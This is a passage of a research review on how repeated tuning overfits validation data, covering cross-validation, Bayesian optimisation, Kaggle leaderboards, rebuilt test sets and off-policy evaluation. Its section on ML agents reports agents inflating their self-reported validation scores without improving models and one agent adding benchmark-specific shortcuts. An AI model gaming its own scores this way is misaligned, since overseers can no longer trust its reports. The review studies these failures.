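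These results come from fairly small tabular datasets with two classes. The comparison also gives every method the same number of configurations, even though the methods need different amounts of compute. Holdout needs one model fit per configuration, 5-fold cross-validation needs five, and 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times needs 25. Someone with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between trying more configurations and scoring fewer of them more accurately.

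The normal model from earlier gives a rough answer. Suppose we can run 500 fits, enough to try 500 configurations with holdout or 100 with 5-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation scores each configuration on five times as many examples, so the variance of its noise is about a fifth as large. The table shows the selected configuration's expected true quality, in standard deviations above the average configuration.

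| Noise in holdout scores, relative to the spread of true quality | Holdout, 500 configurations | 5-fold cross-validation, 100 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.87 |

Cross-validation is the better use of the budget once the noise exceeds about 0.8 times the spread of true quality. Repeating it five times would leave enough fits for only 20 configurations. Even perfect scores would then give no more than 1.87, so repeated cross-validation makes sense mainly when each fit takes little compute or there are few configurations to try.

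### Does Bayesian optimisation overfit the validation split?

Researchers have long known that tuning can overfit validation data. Cawley and Talbot published experiments on this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), cite that paper as evidence that manually tuned models often do better on validation data than on new data. It remained unclear whether search methods that learn from earlier validation scores make the problem worse.

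Schröder and colleagues distinguish two causes of meta-overfitting. **Selection-based overfitting** occurs in any search that keeps the best of many scores, including random search, because the best score is partly luck. **Adaptive overfitting** occurs when a method uses earlier validation scores to decide what to try next. If configurations in some region happen to suit the validation examples, the method will propose more from that region, and their scores will tend to be inflated too.

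To separate the two, Schröder and colleagues measured the gap between validation and test scores for every configuration the search proposed, whether or not the search kept it. They averaged this gap over 100 repeated searches, separately for each try from the first to the 250th. Because this average involves no selection of winners, it should stay near zero throughout for random search. A steady rise for Bayesian optimisation is therefore evidence of adaptive overfitting.

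The experiments tested both methods on 64 data sets: 29 with two classes, 19 with more than two classes and 16 regression tasks. The searches had to choose the learning algorithm and the data preparation steps as well as the hyperparameters. On the larger data sets, each search used 1,000 examples for training and 500 for validation, and the rest were test data.

On Adult, a data set of 48,842 census records, the gap between validation and test performance for newly proposed configurations rose during Bayesian optimisation from about zero to 0.8 points with holdout and 0.5 points with 10-fold cross-validation. The gap for the configuration finally selected was larger, at 2.2 points with holdout and 1.3 with cross-validation, because selection favours configurations that scored well on the validation data partly by chance.

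The upward trend was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 two-class data sets and 16 of the 19 multiclass data sets, even after a strict correction for multiple tests. It was significant on only three of the 16 regression tasks. At the end of Bayesian optimisation with holdout, the selected configuration's validation accuracy was too high by an average of 3.3 points on two-class data sets and 2.9 points on multiclass data sets. The median was 2.3 points for both.

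This is convincing evidence that Bayesian optimisation makes validation scores less accurate, but Schröder and colleagues found that it still gave better test performance than random search, despite its larger meta-overfitting. On Adult, the validation score kept climbing after the test score had levelled off, so the later tries mostly made the reported result more misleading.

Schröder and colleagues also varied the size of the validation split on four two-class data sets. On Adult with 100 validation examples, the configuration selected by Bayesian optimisation had 1.1 times as much meta-overfitting as the one selected by random search. With 5,000 examples, it had 3.3 times as much. They take this as a sign that adaptive overfitting persists even with thousands of validation examples.

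The ratio is hard to interpret, though. It can rise because random search's meta-overfitting gets close to zero. Bayesian optimisation also tries many configurations that are almost equally good, so the choice between them depends more on chance. This would increase selection-based overfitting even if the method had learned nothing about the noise in the validation split. The gap for newly proposed configurations is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

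### Fine-tuned language models

The language tasks in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment are stronger evidence about fine-tuning than Agbaria's bachelor's thesis. Fregonara and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 12 to 142 million parameters, on three tasks, for a total of 21,600 fine-tuned models. They also measured regret against every configuration tried, while Agbaria's overtuning measure compares only incumbents.

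Agbaria's results are still a useful check. Validation accuracy overstated test accuracy by about 0.2 points on SST-2 and just under 0.9 points on BoolQ. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, the average gain equals the average overstatement, so the five tasks can go in one table.

| Task | Validation examples | Average meta-overfitting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 |
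| BoolQ | 1,257 | 0.9 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 8,980 | 0.2 |

The overstatement falls steadily as the validation split grows, even though the two experiments used different models and half of Agbaria's searches used Bayesian optimisation. Validation size may not explain the whole pattern, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and amount of training data. For instance, models are more accurate on SST-2 than on RTE, which makes each example's result less noisy.

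Each of Agbaria's searches tried 30 configurations but picked the best of 300 to 750 validation scores. This is because the experiment scored each model five times per pass through the training data, for two to five passes, and kept its best score. Keeping the best checkpoint from each training run also tunes the training length on the validation split, so the final validation score can benefit from luck in that choice as well as in the choice of hyperparameters.

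The thesis also reports more overtuning in the models with under 5 million parameters than in those with over 30 million, mainly on BoolQ. Each size group has only two models, and they come from different families, so the difference could have causes other than size.

Choosing a prompt doesn't involve training, so it is closer to tuning a merge. Marchenko and Somov's prompt searches, described earlier, suggest that the average loss from choosing a prompt is small. All the fine-tuned models are tiny by current standards. The sampling noise in an accuracy score doesn't depend on a model's size, but the spread of true quality across configurations may, and that spread determines how much the noise matters.

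### Twelve million hyperparameters and 50 images

Tuning can fail completely when there are enough hyperparameters. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization* (Cherian, Taube and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example, which builds on an experiment in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019).

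Weight decay is a form of regularisation that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training. Normally one hyperparameter sets its strength for the whole model. Cherian and colleagues gave every parameter its own weight decay, so ResNet-18, an image classifier, had over 12 million hyperparameters. They trained the model on 50 images and tuned the hyperparameters on another 50.

No one could search such a space by trying configurations one at a time. Methods like the one by Lorraine and colleagues calculate how a small change in each hyperparameter would alter the trained model, and how that would alter the validation loss:

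effect on validation loss = (∂L_V/∂w) × (∂w\*/∂λ)

Here L_V is the validation loss, λ the hyperparameters, w the model's parameters and w\* their values after training. The first factor is the gradient used in ordinary training, but calculated on validation data. The method then adjusts all the hyperparameters at once to lower the validation loss. With millions of hyperparameters, this amounts to training the model on the validation images.

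The tuned models classified at least 49 of the 50 validation images (98%) correctly, and their validation loss was near zero. Their accuracy on new images was far lower and fell substantially as tuning went on.

A grid over two or three hyperparameters can't fail in this way. Choosing one of 100 fixed configurations carries at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, of information from the validation labels into the final model, whereas memorising 50 labels from ten equally common classes takes about 166 bits. Twelve million hyperparameters could carry 12 million bits even if each had only two possible values. Cherian and colleagues note that tuning a single regularisation strength doesn't overfit the validation data, because one number has so little capacity.

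Even so, 50 validation images are too few for a small grid. At 50% accuracy, each score would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the search could easily pick a mediocre configuration and overstate its performance. But because the search would only be choosing among ordinary models, it wouldn't produce one that fits the validation images and little else.

Another experiment by Cherian and colleagues lies between these extremes. They generated 500 examples, half for training and half for validation. Each example had 500 random inputs, only two of which were really related to the label. They then added inputs to a linear model one at a time, using the validation score to decide which to add, so each input was in effect a yes-or-no hyperparameter. Models with better validation scores tended to have worse test scores, so choosing the model with the best validation score was harmful.

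Their remedy is to penalise hyperparameters for which the training and validation data pull the model's parameters in different directions. Across six combinations of classifier and data set, the penalty improved final test accuracy by an average of 12% over a simpler safeguard. They chose the penalty's strength by its performance on data outside the training and validation sets. This probably inflates the improvement somewhat, though they report similar results for a wide range of strengths.

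Lorraine and colleagues found that standard ways of dividing the data, such as keeping 10% for validation, work well when tuning only a few hyperparameters but fail when tuning many. Tuning many hyperparameters requires a large validation split, which leaves less data for training. Retraining the model on both splits after fixing the hyperparameters then becomes vital.

### Remedies and their costs

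The experiments support some remedies much better than others, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Effect on the choice of configuration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More validation data | Better, especially when data is scarce | More labels, or fewer examples for training |
| 5-fold cross-validation | Better than a single fixed holdout split | Five fits per configuration instead of one |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times | Slightly better again | 25 fits per configuration |
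| Reshuffled holdout | Often close to 5-fold cross-validation, but often worse than fixed holdout for log loss | No extra fits, but a much less accurate validation score |
| Separate selection set | Mixed results | Usually less data for training |
| Early stopping | Mixed results | A risk of missing better configurations |
| Cautious selection | Little direct evidence | An extra setting to choose, or more analysis |

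More validation data is the most dependable remedy because it reduces the noise itself. In the earlier example of two configurations that agree on 90% of questions and differ by 2 points, going from 180 validation questions to 720 raises the better one's chance of scoring higher from 80% to about 96%. This requires four times as many labelled questions and model answers.

Schneider and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation as a simple and effective way to reduce overtuning. That is good advice for small data sets and models that train in seconds. For a model that takes a day to train, 25 fits per configuration is usually impractical, and one large holdout split is more realistic.

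Reshuffling adds the least computation when the model has to be trained anyway. People who use it need a separate test split to report performance, because the selected configuration may have scored well on validation only because its split was easy. Schröder and colleagues recommend redrawing the splits at least for the final assessment, so that the reported score doesn't come from the same folds that guided the search.

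In a 2018 doctoral thesis on Bayesian optimisation, Lévesque tested a separate selection set, a portion of the data kept out of the search and used only to choose among the finalists. The experiments used support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on 118 data sets. According to Nagler and colleagues, the selection set lowered overall performance because it left less data for training. The thesis also tested reshuffling, which gave slightly better results on average than fixed splits.

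ML-Plan, an automated machine learning tool from the same year, avoids much of that computation. It searches using 70% of the training data, then retrains the most promising candidates on all of it and combines the scores from both stages. Its developers found that this worked better than ordinary cross-validation alone. Only the most promising candidates need extra fits, so the approach takes much less computation than scoring every configuration more thoroughly.

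Early stopping can reduce computation, but the evidence that it improves the final model is weak. Nagler and colleagues describe earlier work in which it saved computation but slightly lowered performance. It also requires either a sensitivity setting or a good estimate of the noise in the validation score. Its effect on final test scores was mixed in Schneider and colleagues' HEBO searches.

Cautious selection sometimes passes over the top scorer, for example by keeping the current configuration unless a new one beats it by a clear margin. This can't help on average when all scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the configurations. It makes more sense when there is other information, such as a default that has worked well on many tasks. A margin that is too large will reject real improvements.

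Cross-validation and reshuffling share examples between training and validation, so these remedies don't apply to merging or prompt selection, which need no training split. Every configuration can instead be scored on all the examples set aside for tuning, which is better than scoring each one on a random subset.

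## Competitions, replicated test sets and AI agents

The experiments so far used search procedures that researchers chose, usually with at most a few hundred tries. Competitions and long-lived benchmarks show what happens when thousands of people, using their own methods and sometimes competing for prize money, select on the same held-out data for months or years, which would be very hard to stage as an experiment. But they lack experimental control, because nobody assigned some entrants to use the feedback more than others. Most of the configurations people tried and dropped on their own computers also left no record.

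### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, releases the test examples without labels, and entrants submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle divides these examples into a public and a private part without telling entrants which examples are in which part. During the competition, the leaderboard shows only scores on the public part. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end, and they decide the winner. For anyone who uses the leaderboard to choose a model, the public part is a validation split and the private part is a test split.

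*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, a line fitted to all submissions lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The largest competition had over 35,000 submissions, and even its top entries stayed near the diagonal. Many of the 86 competitions with other metrics looked similar, though Kaggle's records don't allow error bars for those.

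The agreement was a little worse among the 10% of submissions with the best public scores, where the fitted line moved about 1 point off the diagonal in two of the four largest accuracy competitions. In one of those two, on speech recognition, the private scores were higher. The public part of its test set had only 3,171 examples, which gives a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so the shift could easily be sampling error shared by all entries.

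In the other, on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores were too high. Accuracy was around 55% and the public part had almost 60,000 examples, so the difference between a submission's two scores has a standard error of only about 0.24 points. Chance probably doesn't explain a 1-point gap. Reuse of the public part may have caused it, or the two parts may have differed slightly. Either way, the gap measures how much the public scores overstated accuracy, not how much private accuracy anyone lost by trusting them.

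Five accuracy competitions had much larger average gaps. The organisers of one confirmed that its public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. The other four had very little data. One had a public part of 90 examples, two had private parts of 100 and 209 examples, and the last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

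They also calculated how likely a random division of the test set would be to produce each submission's gap. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, most often in the top 10% of submissions and least often among teams' first submissions. Overfitting to the public part would produce this pattern. But choosing the top 10% by public score would produce some of it even if nobody adapted to the feedback, because high scores are partly luck. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random division, although all entrants shared one.

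An average over thousands of submissions can hide one entrant who overfits. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes such a case in a Kaggle challenge on detecting the Higgs boson, which had nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had said it was adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its score curve had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data, and it finished eighth. The team clearly overfit, but eighth place in such a large field also shows that much of its progress was real.

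*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel over time, with considerable variance. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by Roelofs and colleagues, because both scores can improve over several months even if the entry with the best public score doesn't have the best private score.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

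Kaggle uses each private split once, but researchers have reported results on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for many years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photos from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions. Fregonara and colleagues used the new CIFAR-10 set, called CIFAR-10.1, to recheck their choices. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images and replicates ImageNet's validation set, because most researchers use that set both to develop their models and to report their results.

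Existing models did much worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, while the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

original accuracy − new accuracy = effect of reuse + effect of different data + sampling error

Sampling error, at about 1 point for 10,000 images, is too small to explain much of the drop in accuracy. To separate the effect of repeated tuning on the same images from that of a difference in the data, "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compares older and newer models. If years of tuning had produced gains that didn't carry over, newer models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. The paper therefore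 attributes the drop mainly to a difference in the data.

A slope above 1 is partly to be expected, because a classifier that is nearly always right tends to lose fewer percentage points than a weaker one when the images get harder. Recht and colleagues model this by giving every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. VGG, a standard network, fell from 93.0% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10, a drop of 0.44 on that scale. The last column below applies the same drop to other classifiers.

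| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | New accuracy if it fell as far as VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 |

Harder images alone would therefore produce nearly the whole pattern, including the steep slope, and the best classifiers show no extra loss for reuse to explain. On ImageNet, the same calculation starting from AlexNet, one of the oldest networks, predicts 73.7% for the top model, which scored 72.2%. Reuse could account for those 1.5 points, but so could sampling error or new images that vary more in difficulty.

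A second experiment showed how easily the data can shift. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed only in the share of labellers who had picked each photo as an example of its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third. This seemingly minor choice about labelling moved average accuracy by about 14 points without any tuning.

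They can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's original score by a similar amount. Their comparison of old and new models wouldn't reveal such inflation, though the inflation wouldn't affect the choice of a model.

### Why reuse did so little damage

The majority-vote attack described earlier shows that reuse can ruin a held-out set in principle. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this seldom happens in practice.

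One explanation is that models make similar mistakes, as Mania and colleagues measured, so few of them can score much higher than the rest by luck. Another is that there are fewer distinct models to choose from than it seems, perhaps few enough for ordinary statistical guarantees to hold. Recht and colleagues point out that almost every network that reaches the test set comes from the same kind of training algorithm and the same training data, and has to fit that data well. They say their results hardly favour one explanation over another.

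Kaggle entrants used many kinds of model, so the similarity of image classifiers can't be the whole explanation, although many entrants probably relied on the same few software libraries. Test set size is the explanation with the most direct support, since four of the five largest gaps occurred in competitions with little data. This is only a correlation, however, and small competitions, which were mostly run for university classes, may also have had less careful organisers.

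A third explanation is that people in effect run the Ladder. Blum and Hardt tried the actual algorithm on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. The rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, so a leaderboard can reveal less without ranking people unfairly. The experiment couldn't measure how much overfitting the Ladder would prevent, because the entrants had already made their submissions in response to Kaggle's ordinary scores.

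### Reordering among the leaders

These results suggest that broad rankings carry over, but someone tuning a model cares mostly about the top of the ranking. The ImageNet models range from 21% to 83% accuracy, and over such a wide range the two rankings can agree almost perfectly even if the top models change places. The model ranked first on the original images came third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, so choosing the original leader would have lost almost no accuracy here.

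Roelofs and colleagues deliberately did not analyze rank changes, because when many entrants have nearly equal scores, noise alone can move them many places without any overfitting. That is a good reason if the question is whether people overfit. But their analysis leaves out how many points lower the public winner scored on the private leaderboard than the best entry there, which is what a practitioner would most like to know.

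Rank changes are also hard to interpret when the final test is small. *MS MARCO* (2021), an analysis of a leaderboard for search engines, estimates that the top public entry would rank third or fourth on private queries, depending on the metric. The public ranking used 5,793 queries and the private one only 45, so the private ranking is much noisier.

Recent work on drug discovery better shows how unstable first place can be. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared 11 prediction methods on 22 data sets about the absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET) of drugs. They averaged 250 scores for each method on each data set, one for each combination of ten ways of dividing the molecules, five folds and five random seeds. Then they checked how often a smaller evaluation would have found the same overall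 leader. With one fold and one seed, it did so 37.2% of the time on the main metric, compared with about 9% by chance.

The top method's lead over the four other methods that combine several neural networks was not statistically significant, so a different winner would often have been about as good. The low figure shows that a single split can't reliably identify the best method, but it doesn't show that choosing a method this way loses much performance.

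Fredsgaard and colleagues found even less agreement when tuning hyperparameters. Each search had 32 configurations. For the median data set, choosing by a single validation fold gave the same configuration as choosing by the average of all five folds only 19.2% of the time for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and 17.8% for a neural network. The single-fold choices also had worse average scores over the five folds, but this was bound to happen because the five-fold choice is by definition the one with the best average. Measuring the real loss would require a separate test set.

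### Test-tuned entries on an open leaderboard

The Therapeutics Data Commons runs public leaderboards for the same 22 data sets. Anyone can download the test labels, so an entrant could tune on them. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, examined the top three entries on each leaderboard, which came to ten distinct models. Only three ran from the published materials, passed the checks and reproduced their reported results. Many of the failures had causes unrelated to tuning, such as missing code or software that no longer worked, but three models had direct or indirect leakage of test data.

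Koleiev and colleagues deliberately overfitted their own models to see what test-set tuning could achieve. They selected molecular features and tuned hyperparameters on the test data instead of the training data, and their scores and leaderboard ranks rose substantially. This doesn't establish that other entrants did the same. The search also had more freedom than ordinary hyperparameter tuning, because it could choose among 23 types of molecular fingerprint (ways of encoding a molecule's structure).

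The result doesn't contradict Fregonara and colleagues, who found stable rankings only when they tuned every architecture on the test set. Koleiev and colleagues compared test-tuned models with entries that others may have tuned without using the test set. On an open leaderboard, nobody can tell from the scores which entries were tuned on it.

### AI agents that write and tune code

AI agents now do much of what Kaggle entrants do. A language model writes a program that trains a model, runs the program, reads the validation score and revises the program, often many times without human help. Each program is in effect a configuration, but the agent can change anything in it, including the code that calculates the validation score.

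A common test of AI agents is *MLE-bench* (2024), which uses 75 past Kaggle competitions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that the benchmark splits each competition's training data into new training and test sets, because the real test labels are usually unavailable. It then compares the agent's test score with the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The benchmark uses the private leaderboard because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public one.

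*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied how such agents search, using 22 of the 75 competitions. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per task, and recorded all its programs with their average validation scores from five-fold cross-validation. A greedy agent always worked on the program with the best score. Two others explored more widely. One used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising programs, and the other used an evolutionary method that also combines programs. At the end, every agent submitted the program with the best validation score.

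Toledo and colleagues plotted the medal rate implied by the validation scores of AIDE, an earlier greedy agent, alongside the rate it actually achieved. Over the 24 hours, the implied rate kept rising, while the actual rate, which is an incumbent test curve, levelled off and even fell slightly. The validation scores therefore increasingly overstated AIDE's performance, and the later hours brought little benefit. Their own agents, however, continued to improve when they had up to five days.

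#### Where the search loses medals

Toledo and colleagues compared three arrangements to find out which use of the validation score causes the harm. In the normal one, validation scores guide the search and determine the final choice. In the second, they still guide the search, but test scores determine the final choice. In the third, the agent uses test scores for both. No real user could run the last two, but they show how much a perfect guide to test performance would help.

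Using test scores only to choose the final program raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the tree-search and evolutionary agents, also using test scores during the search brought no further benefit. Those agents could evidently find strong programs using validation scores, but not pick the best one at the end. For the two greedy agents, using test scores throughout raised the medal rate by 15 and 16.6 points, with more than 60% of the gain coming from the final choice. A greedy search probably suffers more from relying on validation scores because one lucky score can determine what it works on next.

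The 9 to 13 points are a form of test regret, counted in medals and measured against every program the agent tried. They are an upper limit on the real loss, as in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues. Counting medals also makes the size of the loss hard to judge, because two programs with almost identical scores can fall on opposite sides of a medal threshold.

Toledo and colleagues suggest submitting several programs, but the same caution applies. Taking the best test score among the three programs with the highest validation scores added about 10 points to the medal rate. Suppose that on a quarter of the tasks, three equally good programs each have an independent 50% chance of reaching the medal threshold. At least one of them then succeeds 87.5% of the time, which adds about 9 points to the overall medal rate even though no program is better. The results of real programs are partly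 correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still explain a good part of the gain. Submitting several programs helps to win medals where a competition allows it, but someone who has to deploy one program would still need new data to choose among the three.

#### Validation scores that are not comparable

*AIRA_2* (2026) later identified two main causes of the agents' misleading validation scores. Agents report their own scores and can find ways to raise them without improving the model, and they use the same validation data both to guide the search and to make the final choice. Programming errors can also inflate a score, and a favourable random split can give a weaker program the highest score.

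An ordinary grid search scores every configuration in the same way, but an agent may score its programs on different splits. Suppose one program scores 84% on a random split and another scores 81% on a stricter split that keeps related examples on the same side. The second program may well be better, but an agent that compares the two numbers will submit the first.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes this kind of explanation for the loss. (A harness is the software around a language model that runs its programs and manages the search.) The hypothesis is that the loss grows with the number of different validation methods among the programs, rather than with the number of programs. The study didn't test this directly. It tried giving agents strict validation rules and having the harness prepare a fixed split, but with too few runs for a firm conclusion about either.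 The fixed split seems more promising, since it makes the scores comparable whatever the agent does.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that validation scores predicted test performance with 72.2% accuracy. If this is the share of program pairs they ranked correctly, it corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.44. That is well above chance, but too low to rely on a small lead in validation score.

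Selecting a checkpoint, or saved stage of training, on held-out tasks doesn't always lead to a measurably better result. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents train other agents and decide which checkpoint to submit. Claude Opus 5.5 used 56 held-out tasks to choose step 98 over the final step, 111. GPT-6.1 Sol used 26 tasks and chose update 60 of 81. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last checkpoint, and its result was within noise of the others. A score has a standard error of up to 7 points on 56 tasks and 10 points on 26, so neither of the first two agents could have distinguished checkpoints of similar quality. The comparison covers only three agents, which also trained their models differently, so it can't show whether selection helps in general.

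More rounds of feedback don't necessarily widen the gap either. *MLS-Bench* (2026) has agents invent better machine learning methods, then tests those methods in familiar settings and in settings unlike those the agents worked on. For most models, the gap between the two settings shrank from the first proposal to the final submission.

A gap alone is also poor evidence of overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, controls for this by scoring a fixed reference design on the same two sets of cases. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases.

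*OWE-Bench* also examines the seven tasks on which development scores predicted hidden scores least well. On one, an agent had to make MicroPython, a small version of the Python language, run faster. It added shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs but left the core of the system unchanged. On another, the agent relied on scores that were too noisy to distinguish its page layouts. In five of the seven, the main failure was that the agent never tested on cases like the hidden ones.

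## When validation and test scores measure different things

In most of the experiments so far, the validation score was a noisy measurement of the right quantity, so more validation data would have led to better choices. More data doesn't help if the score measures the wrong quantity. The earlier model then needs another term:

validation score = true quality in later use + bias + sampling error

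Adding validation examples reduces only the sampling error. A bias that is the same for every configuration is harmless. But if the biases vary between configurations as much as true quality does, and are unrelated to it, the correlation between validation score and true quality can't rise above 0.71, no matter how large the validation split is.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

Suppose an online shop has records of which item it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked. It wants to use them to train a better policy, which is a rule for choosing items to show. The policy that produced the records is called the logging policy, and training a new policy from these records is called off-policy learning. Tuning is difficult because the records don't show how visitors would have responded to items they never saw.

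The standard solution, inverse propensity scoring, gives extra weight to records where the logging policy happened to take an action that the new policy favours:

estimated value = average of (new policy's probability of the action / logging policy's probability) × reward

This estimate is unbiased if the logging policy has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose the new policy always shows an item that the logging policy shows 1% of the time, and half the visitors who see it click. About 10 of 1,000 records involve that item, and each click adds 10 percentage points to the estimated click rate. The standard error is about 22 points, the same as in a direct test on five visitors. If the new policy were almost identical to the logging policy, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

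Luck makes the choice of configuration worse here because some scores are much noisier than others. It wouldn't if every score were equally noisy. Suppose a search compares 50 cautious policies with a true click rate of 58% and 50 risky ones with a true rate of 50%. If the standard errors are 1.6 points for the cautious policies and 22 for the risky ones, and the errors are independent, the best cautious policy will appear to reach about 62% and the best risky one about 100%. The search will almost certainly choose a risky policy, whose true click rate is 8 points lower.

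Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, analyse this problem using two kinds of regret:

generalisation regret = true value of the best configuration − true value of the chosen one

validation regret = highest estimated value − estimated value of the chosen configuration

Both cover the whole search space. If overestimation means estimated value minus true value, then

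generalisation regret = validation regret + (overestimation of the chosen configuration − overestimation of the truly best one) + C

C is the estimated value of the truly best configuration minus the highest estimated value. It is never positive and doesn't depend on which configuration the search chooses. Suppose the truly best policy in the example has an estimated click rate of 60%. Then validation regret is 0, the difference in overestimation is 50 − 2 = 48 points, and C is 60 − 100 = −40 points, so generalisation regret is 0 + 48 − 40 = 8 points.

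Saito and Nomura conclude that a search can do well on validation regret and still choose badly if it finds heavily overestimated configurations. The equation holds for any search, so we can't use it to tell how often this happens. C also cancels much of the overestimation, so an overestimate of 50 points loses only 8 here.

### When tuning made the policy worse

Saito and Nomura simulated data with ten possible actions, so they could calculate every policy's true value. In each search, they used 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for validation, and tried 1,000 configurations using TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation. One hyperparameter controlled how strongly the new policy favoured the action with the highest predicted reward. Raising it can produce policies with very large weights, which make their scores very noisy.

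The results, averaged over 25 runs, depended on the logging policy. When the logging policy chose actions at random, tuning found a much better policy. When it was moderately good, the validation score rose a great deal but true performance hardly changed. When it already achieved 97% of the best possible value, tuning produced a substantially worse policy, even though the search had started from the logging policy. The validation score improved in all three cases.

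Random search did about as well as TPE with the first two logging policies and better with the near-optimal one, despite its lower validation scores. TPE tried heavily overestimated configurations more often. In the experiments by Schröder and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation's scores were also more inflated than random search's, but it still chose better configurations. Unequal noise in the logging-policy experiments may explain the difference, since the accuracy scores of ordinary classifiers tend to be about equally noisy.

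Saito and Nomura propose two corrections. One ranks configurations by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a multiple of the standard error. The other mixes each new policy with the logging policy, and increases the logging policy's share if the logging policy keeps outperforming the new candidates by a statistically significant margin. If the logging policy outperforms all of them, the search returns it unchanged.

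With the near-optimal logging policy, the corrected search avoided the large loss. The lower bound improved final performance by 1.6% and the mixing improved it by 23.6%, so most of the benefit came from staying close to a policy that was already excellent. With the random logging policy, the same corrections slowed the search.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. On click records from a fashion shop with 240 items, the corrected search reached an estimated click rate of 0.5214%, compared with 0.5199% for the ordinary search. Even a direct test on 100,000 visitors would have a standard error of about 0.023 percentage points, 15 times the difference between the two searches.

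*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) tests other confidence bounds for choosing among 48 policies on synthetic data. Of the three bounds compared, a new one that adapts to the variance of the estimates was best or statistically tied for best in every case. The bounds were compared only with each other, so the results don't show how much they improve on choosing by the plain estimate.

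More logged data helps when the estimate is unbiased. Saito and Nomura prove that the exaggeration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but they assume every weighted reward lies between 0 and 1. With weights up to 100, the same kind of guarantee would require 10,000 times as many records.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows the difference between noise and bias. Best-of-N means sampling N answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest reward score, so N is a hyperparameter. As the logged validation data grew, two weighted estimators became more accurate and more likely to identify the best N, but a third, called the plug-in, remained biased.

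A biased estimate can still be the better guide if it is much less noisy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares weighted estimates with model-based ones, which predict the outcomes of actions nobody took. Model-based estimates picked the best policy more often on data where the true values were known. Weighted estimates did better on data from randomised trials, but there the study had to use a weighted estimate to identify the "best" policy. A validation score can look more reliable than it is when it is checked against the same kind of estimate.

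### Effects that no one can observe

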